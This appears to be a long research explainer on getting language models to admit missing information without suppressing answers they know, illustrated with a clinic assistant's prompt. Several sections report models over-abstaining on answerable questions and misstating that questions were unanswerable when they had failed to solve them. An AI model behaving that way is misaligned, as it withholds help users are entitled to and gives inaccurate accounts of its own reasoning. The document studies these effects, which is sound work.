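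Newer models still make mistakes with negative questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", then asked them again with a "not" inserted. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer for about 40% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for about 52%. Few people would ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so the models may have treated some of the negations as mistakes in the question.

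In four open models, Yoon and colleagues found that "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens another of the same type. For example, it may weaken "Madrid" and strengthen "Paris." This weakening may not be enough when a model is very confident in the original answer, and open models did repeat confident answers more often. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found that models respond internally to a negation even when they still choose the wrong answer.

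This may be one reason why pretended ignorance is harder to sustain than real ignorance, since a model that doesn't know a parking price favors no particular price as strongly as it favors a fact it remembers.

### Can naming something make a model say it?

People who try not to think of a white bear often end up thinking of one. If models behave like this, a prompt that names something forbidden could make the model more likely to produce it.

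Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 2,500 questions with one-word answers while banning the expected word. For example, the model had to name the capital of France without using "Paris". It broke the ban in 5% of replies when it had less than a 20% chance of saying the word without the ban, and in 44% when that chance was at least 80%. Most failures occurred because the ban was too weak to overcome the model's existing tendency to say the word.

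The ban sometimes backfired. In 62 of 1,004 questions where the model had been unlikely to say the word, the banned word became its top answer. In those 62, the ban raised the word's probability by 41 percentage points on average.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that the instruction "do not mention X" raised the probability of X in several open models, most of them small or old. The newest-generation model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no effect. Their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text, so part of the rise may come from the word having just been mentioned. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its experiments detected a forbidden concept in a model's internal activity, but less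 strongly than when the prompt mentioned the concept without forbidding it.

The entry "no parking prices" adds little that could prime the model, because it only names a topic the patient's question has already raised. An instruction such as "Do not tell patients that parking costs $4 an hour" puts a specific price into the context, and the model might repeat it. The developer should therefore leave sample prices out of the list.

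### Does negative wording itself do harm?

Some people advise prompt writers to replace every "don't" with a positive instruction. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested such changes by wording one rule about length in several ways. The table shows how often 11 models followed each version, with eight words as the example length.

| Instruction | Followed |
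|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words." | 50% |
| "Answer using exactly eight words." | 50% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words." | 47% |
| "Never use more or fewer than eight words." | 41% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words." | 39% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight." | 29% |

The double negative in the first row worked as well as the plain instruction, so negation can't be the whole explanation. Zhan and colleagues also tested nine models with a positive sentence that put the number at the end: "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight." Compliance was 37%, compared with 55% for the plain instruction and 34% for the version in the last row. The position of the key detail may therefore matter about as much as whether the sentence is negative.

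In Vasileva's experiment, a ban on a particular word was among the rules least affected by adding others. With eight or more rules in force, models followed it 89% as often as when it was the only rule. For the average rule, with eight in force, the figure was about 57%. A word ban is easy to follow because the model doesn't have to count anything or keep track of its progress.

Developers therefore have no good reason to remove "no" and "not" from the list, but they should keep entries short and put the topic first. "Parking prices: not recorded" is safer than "Among the things these records do not contain is the price of parking." This is a modest inference, because counting words is a very different task from admitting that a price is missing.

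### Position, length and later messages

Models don't always give equal weight to everything in a prompt. In IFScale, models given lists of 150 to 200 words left out later words more often than earlier ones, but the order mattered little with shorter lists. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared five positions for a rule in a programming assistant's instruction file and detected no difference, though the study could have missed a small one.

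Eliav also compared putting 160 rules in the system prompt with putting them in the user's message. The user's message worked better for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 6.6 percentage points) and Qwen 35B, but worse for Gemini 3.5 Flash (by 8.7 points) and Qwen 27B. The position made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither position is best for every model, so a developer can only find out which one suits a given model by testing. The same is true of the layout changes in Zhang's role-playing experiments.

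The amount of other text matters mainly when there is a lot of it. Eliav wrote a program to generate facts about thousands of invented star systems, guilds and creatures, then asked five models for single facts. With up to about 64,000 tokens of text (a token is on average somewhat shorter than a word), each model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 38% right when the text was plain, but 82% to 87% in three other formats. Claude Sonnet 5 had similar trouble only at 512,000 tokens, where it got 67% to 87% right.

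Finding "no parking prices" in a long prompt is a similar task, but the answers to Eliav's questions were in the text. When the patient asks for a price, the model has to find a statement that the prompt doesn't include one.

Long conversations seem to be a bigger problem. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a test of whether models keep to constraints such as a style or language over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, compliance fell by more than 11% for a single constraint and by more than 38% for several at once. Kutomanov also describes an earlier test in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points.

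The clinic's list may not fade at the same rate as a style rule, because a style rule applies to every reply while a listed gap applies only when someone asks about it. But in an experiment by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini abstained less after a run of answerable questions, which suggests some risk. The clinic's software could add the list again alongside the patient's latest message, which would make the prompt slightly longer. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that an instruction inserted while the model was reasoning had a large effect.

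### When the patient assumes there is an answer

Patients may mention a price themselves, as in "Can I pay the $4 parking fee by card?" If the model answered only the question about cards, it would seem to confirm the $4 fee.

Eliav tested two related situations with the invented world. In the first, the user stated a wrong figure and asked for confirmation, such as that a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave 412,000. The models rarely agreed with the user. The highest rate under any condition was 8.3%, and most were 3% or lower. In the second, the user asked for a fact that the text never gave, and the models fabricated an answer in none of 5,760 replies.

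That second result is far better than most of those described so far. A general reluctance to answer may explain part of it, since Claude Haiku 4.5 went from always responding to the wrong figures to declining 90% of the time as the text grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. But with the short text it was clearly being selective, because it answered other questions and still invented nothing. The fictional world probably helped too, because the models had never encountered its stars, so nothing about them was familiar enough to suppress the default of declining.

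The clinic's situation is harder in both respects, because its records contain no price to compare with the patient's $4 and car parks are familiar. The entry "Parking prices: not recorded" at least gives the model a basis for replying that it can't confirm the fee.

A patient may also press for an answer by saying "Just give me a rough idea," but none of these experiments included a user who kept asking. Eliav cites a study of 38 people in which models agreed more with a user's earlier opinions as conversation history and stored memories accumulated, so a patient who keeps asking might get an answer from some models.

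Some prompts in Vasileva's experiment contained rules that no reply could satisfy together, which hints at what models do when a request conflicts with a rule. When models had to avoid the letter "e" but include a word such as "telephone", they included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When they had to avoid digits but also provide numbers with a given sum, they avoided digits 91% of the time and never provided the sum. So a model can follow a prohibition even when the prompt also demands figures. However, both rules came from the same person, whereas in the clinic's case the developer writes the list and the patient applies the pressure.

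### "Do not state the price" or "the price is not recorded"?

The developer could write the parking entry as a prohibition, "Do not state the price of parking", or as a description, "The price of parking is not recorded". Under the threshold rule, the prohibition lowers the reward for giving a price, while the description also lowers the model's estimate of how likely its guess is to be right.

A prohibition and a description can lead to different replies. The prohibition suggests that a price exists and that the clinic wants to keep it private, so the model might tell the patient that it isn't allowed to say. The prohibition also may not apply when the patient mentions $4, because agreeing with a price isn't quite the same as stating one. The description covers both cases.

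None of the studies above compares these wordings for telling a model that it lacks a fact. The closest is *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026), which tested a passage from the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The passage told the model which tools not to use while saving changes to code. Mason rewrote it as a status list beginning "Disabled:" and tested both versions with four models in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. The rewrite reduced the variation between languages by 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had ignored the original completely in Mandarin, followed the rewritten version every time.

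This is weak support for descriptions. Haiku already followed the original perfectly in English, so the rewrite could not improve on it there. Mason ran only three trials per question, the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and the rewrite also turned sentences into a list. The paper gives two conflicting results for Gemini's response to the original passage in Mandarin. "Disabled" also describes a tool the model must not use, rather than a fact it lacks.

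The better argument for the description is that it is true and tells the model what it can say to the patient. But if the developer has to leave the note about Dr. Osei's departure in the context, the instruction "Do not discuss staff changes" is better because it is honest. The description "Staff changes are not recorded" would be false, and the model would have the note that contradicts it.

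## How often do these statements suppress answers the model could have given?

A statement that makes a model decline more questions will usually make it decline some that it could have answered. Each time this happens at the clinic, a patient has to ring reception about something that is in the records. Most of the experiments described so far measured this loss by comparing the number of correct answers under two prompts. This can exaggerate the loss, because some of the missing correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

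### An "Unknown" option on logic questions

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models often abstain because the prompt offers the option, not because they are uncertain. For a revised version of the study, they gave three 2026 models 1,000 logic questions, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some facts. Half came from FLD, a set of computer-generated proofs with up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in everyday language. Every question had a definite answer.

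The models answered each question once with the options "True" and "False", and once with "Unknown" added. Adding "Unknown" lowered average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to 60%, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions. When the researchers added the same option to 2,000 four-choice questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

They then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option is called.

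The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the difference. When the true/false questions gained a third option, their instruction changed from asking whether the conclusion was true or false to asking whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". The prompts with random words kept this instruction, so a model could work out what "Triangular" stood for. The four-option prompts had no similar cue that a question might be unanswerable.

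### Known answers or lucky guesses?

A guess on a true/false question is right half the time. To find out whether the models had known the answers they withheld, Ling and colleagues repeated the abstained questions without the "Unknown" option. The models got about 66% right. If they knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, so *k* = 0.32.

By this estimate, the models could have correctly answered about a third of the questions they had declined to answer. The researchers treat the estimate as a lower bound, but it may be too high. The repeat test gave the models their earlier reasoning and an instruction to pay more attention because the question could be solved.

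The original runs give a lower figure. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points when the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions, so about 57% of the withheld answers would have been right, assuming the option did not affect the other answers. That makes *k* about 15%. The option therefore suppressed known answers to between 5% and 11% of all questions, rather than 20%.

The same reasoning gives a benchmark for each model. If a model's accuracy without the option to abstain is *a*, it answered a share 2*a* − 1 of the questions without guessing. With the option, a model that abstained instead of guessing would get that same share right. The table compares this benchmark with the actual results.

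| Model and questions | Correct without the option | Correct with the option | Benchmark | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 56.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 23.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 68.4% | 22.2% |
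| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 15.4% |

In every row, the actual score is within 4 points of the benchmark. Ling and colleagues present GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD as their clearest evidence that abstentions don't reflect genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more questions than it had answered correctly. But its accuracy without the option to abstain implies that it was guessing on about 76% of the questions, so abstaining on 69% was not excessive. When it had to answer the questions it had abstained on, it got 52.5% right, close to the 50% expected by chance.

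This calculation assumes that a model either has the answer or has no information about it. Its confidence in every answer it withheld might instead have been 66%. Under the threshold rule, abstaining would then be right if the penalty for wrong answers were high enough, so the repeat test alone can't show that the abstentions were mistakes.

The models were also selective, abstaining on 85.1% of 600 other questions whose correct answer was "Unknown". Among Google's Gemma models, post-training greatly increased needless abstention in the smaller versions but barely changed it in the two largest. The exact rates may not apply to publicly available models, because the three main models ran on a partner company's servers and performed very differently from their public versions.

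### Evidence from the reasoning and the network

Ling and colleagues also argue that the models reason their way to the right answer but then give a different one. To test this, they used a separate classifier to judge whether each model's written reasoning supported "true", "false" or neither. When "Unknown" was an option, the share of reasoning that failed to support the correct answer rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%, while accuracy fell by much more.

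However, the questions the model abstained from answering give little support to this claim. The model's reasoning on those questions supported the correct answer 40.6% of the time, the opposite answer 37.4% of the time, and neither the rest of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the first two figures are too close to distinguish from an even split.

One of the researchers' examples looks more like a reasoning error than a suppressed answer. The question was whether Jack is an iPhone. The premises imply that Jack is human, and they state that Jack is either a human or a phone, so the answer is "false". GPT-5.4-nano noted that Jack could be human, missed that Jack must be, and answered "Uncertain". The researchers count its reasoning as having reached "false", but it showed only that Jack didn't have to be an iPhone, which is a reason to answer "Uncertain".

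In a second example, the option did suppress an answer. Without it, GPT-5.4-nano produced a complete five-step proof. With it, the model found no single fact that stated what it needed and stopped searching before it had a finished proof to override.

The researchers then converted the internal activity at each of the 33 layers of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, into probabilities for the next word. Adding the "Unknown" option raised the probability of "unknown" mainly in the last eight layers. The rise was largest in the version trained on example answers, smaller in the base model, and slight in a version trained by reinforcement learning. This links the behaviour to training on examples. But some rise was to be expected, because the prompt without the option never mentioned "unknown". The researchers also didn't directly check whether the earlier layers contained the correct answer.

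The three main models were also asked whether they had abstained because the question was unanswerable or because they had failed to solve it. They chose the first explanation in at least 94.6% of cases. A clinic's assistant that did the same might tell a patient that the records don't give Dr. Osei's hours when they do.

### When the model demonstrably knew the answer

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence because they first sorted questions by whether each model knew the answer. During sorting, the models could reason first and could say they didn't know. The researchers then tested the models with and without an option to reply "Unanswerable". Of the known questions that each model answered correctly without this option, the table shows the share on which it abstained when the option was available.

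| Model | "Yes" answers | "No" answers | "No" answers, choosing between two statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 25% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 60% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 7% | 5% |

Models lost "no" answers more often than "yes" answers. In the last column, they chose between two full statements, such as "Dr. Osei works on Thursdays" and "Dr. Osei does not work on Thursdays", and lost fewer answers. Song and colleagues suggest that models tend to say "no" when they lack knowledge, so an abstention option replaces many of these unfounded replies, including some that are correct. For GPT-4o, the option replaced 55% of correct "no" answers when the model lacked the relevant knowledge and 7% when it knew the answer.

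Some of the lost answers may have required the step-by-step reasoning that the models could do during sorting. All four models are also from 2024. Still, the pattern suggests that the clinic's developer should include questions whose correct answer is "no" when testing for over-abstention.

Wording can matter more than the tests with "Triangular" suggest. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small models on images degraded by fog or murky water. One model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 96% of questions about clear images, but chose "I don't know" for only 48% when that was the option instead. Naming the reason helped another model, which abstained 85% of the time with the longer option and 53% with "I don't know" when fog reduced visibility to 7.8 metres.

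Strict instructions can also suppress answers that retrieval has found. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, 10 of them unanswerable. A simple retrieval system with a strict refusal instruction declined all 10, but it also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each of three runs. In about half of these refusals of answerable questions, the system had retrieved at least one supporting passage. In the other half, it had retrieved none, so declining was reasonable given what the model could see.

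MARO, the researchers' more elaborate system, never gave a bare refusal, whether or not the question was answerable. When a question was unanswerable, it usually admitted the gap and then added related information. For example, when asked for a city's 2024 budget for one bus service, it reported the subsidies for other bus services in 2019 and 2020. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how many answers the refusal instruction alone suppressed.

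### Statements that are out of date or too broad

An outdated list of gaps can also suppress answers. For example, the clinic might add parking prices but leave them on the system prompt's list of missing information. None of these studies tested outdated entries, but in Zhang's role-playing experiments, most of the leading models kept to a stated limit even when the forbidden fact was in their context. If they treat an outdated entry the same way, the models that follow instructions best will be the most likely to withhold the new prices.

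Xie and colleagues met a version of this problem when they built their test of search. An older dataset included a question about when JJ, a character in a television series, died. Its makers labelled the question unanswerable because JJ was still alive when they compiled the dataset. Xie and colleagues removed the question because a search might find a later episode in which JJ dies.

Knowledge cutoffs can also suppress answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose official cutoff was October 2023, replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When a system prompt put its cutoff in November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have been able to give the date all along, but failed to because of what it had learned about its cutoff. But Paleka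 and colleagues note that it could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

Models can also deny real events. Willison reports that Anthropic had to state in its Claude 4.6 prompt that Donald Trump was president. Without that sentence, the model would deny that he was, because of its cutoff and its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the sentence for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff. Willison also quotes the Opus 5 prompt's notice about suspended models, where Anthropic specifies that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened".

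Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, reports that ChatGPT 5.2 denied that the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado had won the prize. When shown a *New York Times* passage that mentioned her win, the model called the passage wrong and suggested that the newspaper had confused two prizes.

None of these cases shows that a cutoff notice caused a denial. Earp's conversation doesn't include ChatGPT's system prompt, and in the Trump case a statement in the prompt corrected the problem. The models more likely made the closed-world assumption, treating events missing from their training data as events that hadn't happened. A cutoff notice should therefore say that events may have happened since the cutoff, as Anthropic's does in instructing Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims it can't verify.

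A scope boundary can be too broad from the start. In one of its 2026 prompts, Anthropic tells Claude that it can search the online documentation for Claude Tag, a way to use Claude in the messaging app Slack, but then immediately says that Claude "has no documentation access". If Claude took the second statement literally, it would decline to answer a question about Claude Tag even when it could have looked up the answer.

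The clinic can reduce the risk by dating its entries. An entry such as "Parking prices: not recorded as of 1 December" remains true after the clinic adds a price, and the date suggests that the model should use a newer record if there is one.

### A break-even rule

Whether a cue is worth its cost depends partly on how many questions have no answer. Let *u* be that share, *g* the cue's gain in abstention recall, and *l* the drop in the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. Out of *N* questions, the cue prevents *Nug* fabrications and loses *N*(1 − *u*)*l* correct answers. If a fabrication does as much harm as a lost answer, the cue is worthwhile when

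*ug* > (1 − *u*)*l*, or *u* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

In Xie and colleagues' experiments on models that could search, a cue raised average abstention recall by 10.0 points and lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 points, so the break-even share is 1.5/11.5, or about 13%.

If a fabrication does *c* times as much harm as a lost answer, the rule becomes

*u* > *l*/(*cg* + *l*).

With *c* at 10, the break-even share falls to 1.5/101.5, or about 1.5%. If 50 of every 1,000 questions from patients have no answer, the cue would prevent 5 fabrications and lose about 14 correct answers. That is worthwhile if a fabrication does ten times as much harm as a lost answer, but not if they do equal harm.

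The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Gain in recall (points) | Loss of correct answers (points) | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, fabrication costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6 | 2.0 | 26% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2 | 5.5 | 24% | 3.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.3 | 0.5 | 13% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.2 | 0.7 | 12% | 1.3% |
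| Kimi-K2 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.3 | none | 0% | 0% |

The figures for individual models are rough, since a loss like o4-mini's amounts to only about 3 of 594 questions. The value of *u* must come from real use, because half the questions in this benchmark have no answer, and Xie and colleagues warn that this mix may not match what people actually ask.

Of the clinic's two invented prompts, the more specific one raised abstention recall by 20 points and lowered correct answers by 8.6. These effects cancel out when 8.6/28.6, or 30%, of the questions are unanswerable. The developer's test had that share, so both prompts scored 79.

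A developer should compare each prompt with the best alternative as well as with having no instruction. In the tests by Madhusudhan and colleagues on long documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a break-even share of about 4% for the clause that threatened the developer with prison and 24% for the instruction to look for missing evidence. Both seem reasonable compared with the standard prompt, but switching from the threat to the evidence check gained only 12 points of recall and lost 19 points of accuracy. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, that switch would be worthwhile only when more than 61% of questions had no answer.

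When fabrications are costlier than lost answers, the rule understates the benefit of a cue, because it ignores wrong answers to answerable questions. In the logic experiment, the "Unknown" option reduced these from about 20.6% to 6.0% of replies while adding abstentions on 34.5%. Even if every question had an answer, the option would reduce total harm when

20.6*c* > 6.0*c* + 34.5,

which is true when a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless abstention.

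The rule can also help decide whether to keep an old entry in a list of gaps, with *u* as the chance that the fact is still missing. Suppose that without the entry, the clinic's assistant would invent a missing price 30% of the time and state a recorded price correctly 83% of the time. With the entry, it would always withhold the price. If an invented price and a withheld one do equal harm, the entry is worth keeping when *u* is above 83/113, or about 73%. If an invented price does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 22%.

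## Can abstention training replace statements in the prompt?

So far, the clinic's developer has changed only the text the model receives. A company that builds models can also use *abstention training*, which adjusts a model's weights so that it abstains when it lacks the answer. If this worked perfectly, the assistant would decline to give a parking price even if the prompt never mentioned parking.

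### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

One approach is to *fine-tune* a model, which means continuing its training on example questions and answers, after changing some of the answers to "I don't know". It takes four steps:

1. Ask the model each training question many times.
2. Mark a question as unknown if none of the replies is correct.
3. Replace the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", and keep the other answers.
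4. Fine-tune the model on the edited set.

*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a well-known version. Its main method keeps every correct answer and trains the model to express its uncertainty with each one. A variant replaces the answers, as in step 3. In tests on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, models trained with the variant refused nearly all unanswerable questions, while models given ordinary fine-tuning rarely refused.

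In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the replacement method to compare it with their own, asking the model each question 256 times. In step 2, a question keeps its answer even if the model gets it right only once in those 256 attempts, so the training teaches the model to state something it almost never gets right. The labels also fit only the model that produced them, because another model will miss different questions.

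The method can also fail on new subjects. After training on factual questions, a model that had previously solved 83% of a set of school maths problems replied "I don't know" to 91.3% of them.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model answers each question several times, and training compares each reply with the rest of the group:

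advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. The table shows how this applies to groups of four replies, with one abstention in each group.

| Replies in the group | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
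| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 3 correct, 1 abstention | +0.58 | −1.73 | none |

In the first row, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the abstention's advantage is 0.75/0.43 = 1.73. If abstaining scored −1, like a wrong answer, all four replies would have the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the group.

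Training favors abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in a group. Wei and colleagues say that groups with at least one correct answer discourage abstention, but the second row is an exception. The reward is equivalent to the threshold rule with *t* at 50%, because the penalty for a wrong answer is as large as the credit for a correct one.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the averages, with and without retrieved documents. The remaining replies were abstentions.

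| Method | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| Relabelling | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

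Without documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 32.6 percentage points and correct ones by 1.1. Relabelling reduced wrong answers by 19.6 points and correct ones by 12.2. TruthRL's trade-off was less favourable for Qwen2.5-7B, where wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% but correct ones fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Before TruthRL training, giving Llama documents increased its correct answers but also slightly increased its wrong ones. After the training, documents raised correct answers by 13 points and lowered wrong ones by almost 2. The training therefore didn't stop the model from using facts in its context, which matters for a clinic whose facts are all in the records.

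Ordinary fine-tuning eliminated abstention. Wei and colleagues suggest that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to go beyond its knowledge. A clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own records to avoid a long prompt might therefore get more invented answers.

On a harder subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of the questions and got the rest wrong. Some of the other methods got nearly all of these questions wrong. TruthRL also performed well on the school maths problems, solving 84.6% and abstaining on 2.7%.

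### Training can set the threshold

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *r*, a model with a chance *p* of being right should answer when

*p* − (1 − *p*) > *r*, or *p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

The table shows this threshold alongside the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
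| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with the reward, as the rule predicts. In the experiments by Moon and by Kim and Jung, by contrast, changing a penalty stated in the prompt made almost no difference. A payoff applied in training shapes behaviour much more reliably than one described in the prompt.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their main score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the third model would score higher than the second, 51.6 to 49.2. If each abstention counts as a small harm, the third model is also better when a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an abstention, so a clinic would probably prefer it.

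Giving the model a bonus for abstaining on questions it had missed before training lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels marking those questions, which stayed fixed while what the model could answer changed during training. The basic reward avoids this problem because it is based on each new group of replies.

Later methods refine the reward. The scheme by Tong and colleagues, described earlier, gives more credit for asking for a missing premise than for declining. The model should respond with a question when a parent asks "How much should I give my son?", but a reward that treats all abstentions alike doesn't favor asking over declining.

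### Training that reduces abstention

Reinforcement learning can also make models abstain less. Developers often use it to improve reasoning by training models on maths problems that all have answers and rewarding only correct solutions. AbstentionBench found lower abstention recall in models with reasoning training. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the drop by testing the same models before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before and 8% after.

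Every problem included the instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The test counted only that exact reply, so the models presumably saw the instruction in the test too. If so, the training had nearly cancelled the effect of telling the models they could abstain.

Shi and colleagues propose replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems, for example by deleting a condition, making it vague or removing the question itself. In one problem, the task is to find which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, given that the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Without the starting point, a model with the standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That is correct if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but if they run from 1 to 69, the answer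 is 7. A model trained partly on unanswerable problems replied "I don't know."

The table compares training on solvable problems alone with training in which 10% were unanswerable.

| Model | Declined unanswerable maths problems | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Solved school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
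| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model learned little until 30% of the problems were unanswerable. But at 50%, both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama had an average accuracy on solvable problems about 10 points lower than with no unanswerable problems.

The gain on factual questions is striking because the models had practised only on maths. But Shi and colleagues measured over-abstention only on maths, not on factual questions that have answers, so some of the 99% could come from a general reluctance to answer factual questions. Relabelling had a similar effect in reverse when it made a model decline maths problems.

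Shi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations were faulty. If some of those problems still had answers, the training rewarded the model for declining to answer them, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

The reward also teaches something different from TruthRL's. On a solvable problem, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. On an unanswerable one, only abstaining earns 1. So if *v* is the chance that the problem is unanswerable, abstaining earns *v* on average and answering earns *p*, and the model should answer when

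*p* > *v*.

Under this training, a model that is sure a problem can be solved should guess even if its guess has only a 1% chance of being right. The training teaches a model to spot missing information in the question, while TruthRL also teaches it to decline an answerable question when it doesn't know the answer. An assistant for the clinic needs the first skill when a patient leaves out a detail and the second when the patient asks about something obscure.

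### How often leading models invent answers

Companies seldom say how much of their training concerns abstention, but tests of the finished models show the result. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models answer in their own words and can't search.

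Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page with the current results, defines the hallucination rate as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one, so a model that always guesses scores close to 100%, no matter how much it knows.

The table shows four models from late 2026, at the settings in brackets. The Gemini 4 figures and Opus 5.5's hallucination rate and net score come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so readers can estimate the missing figures.

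| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate falls to 4% at its medium reasoning setting, the lowest of any model on the current list.

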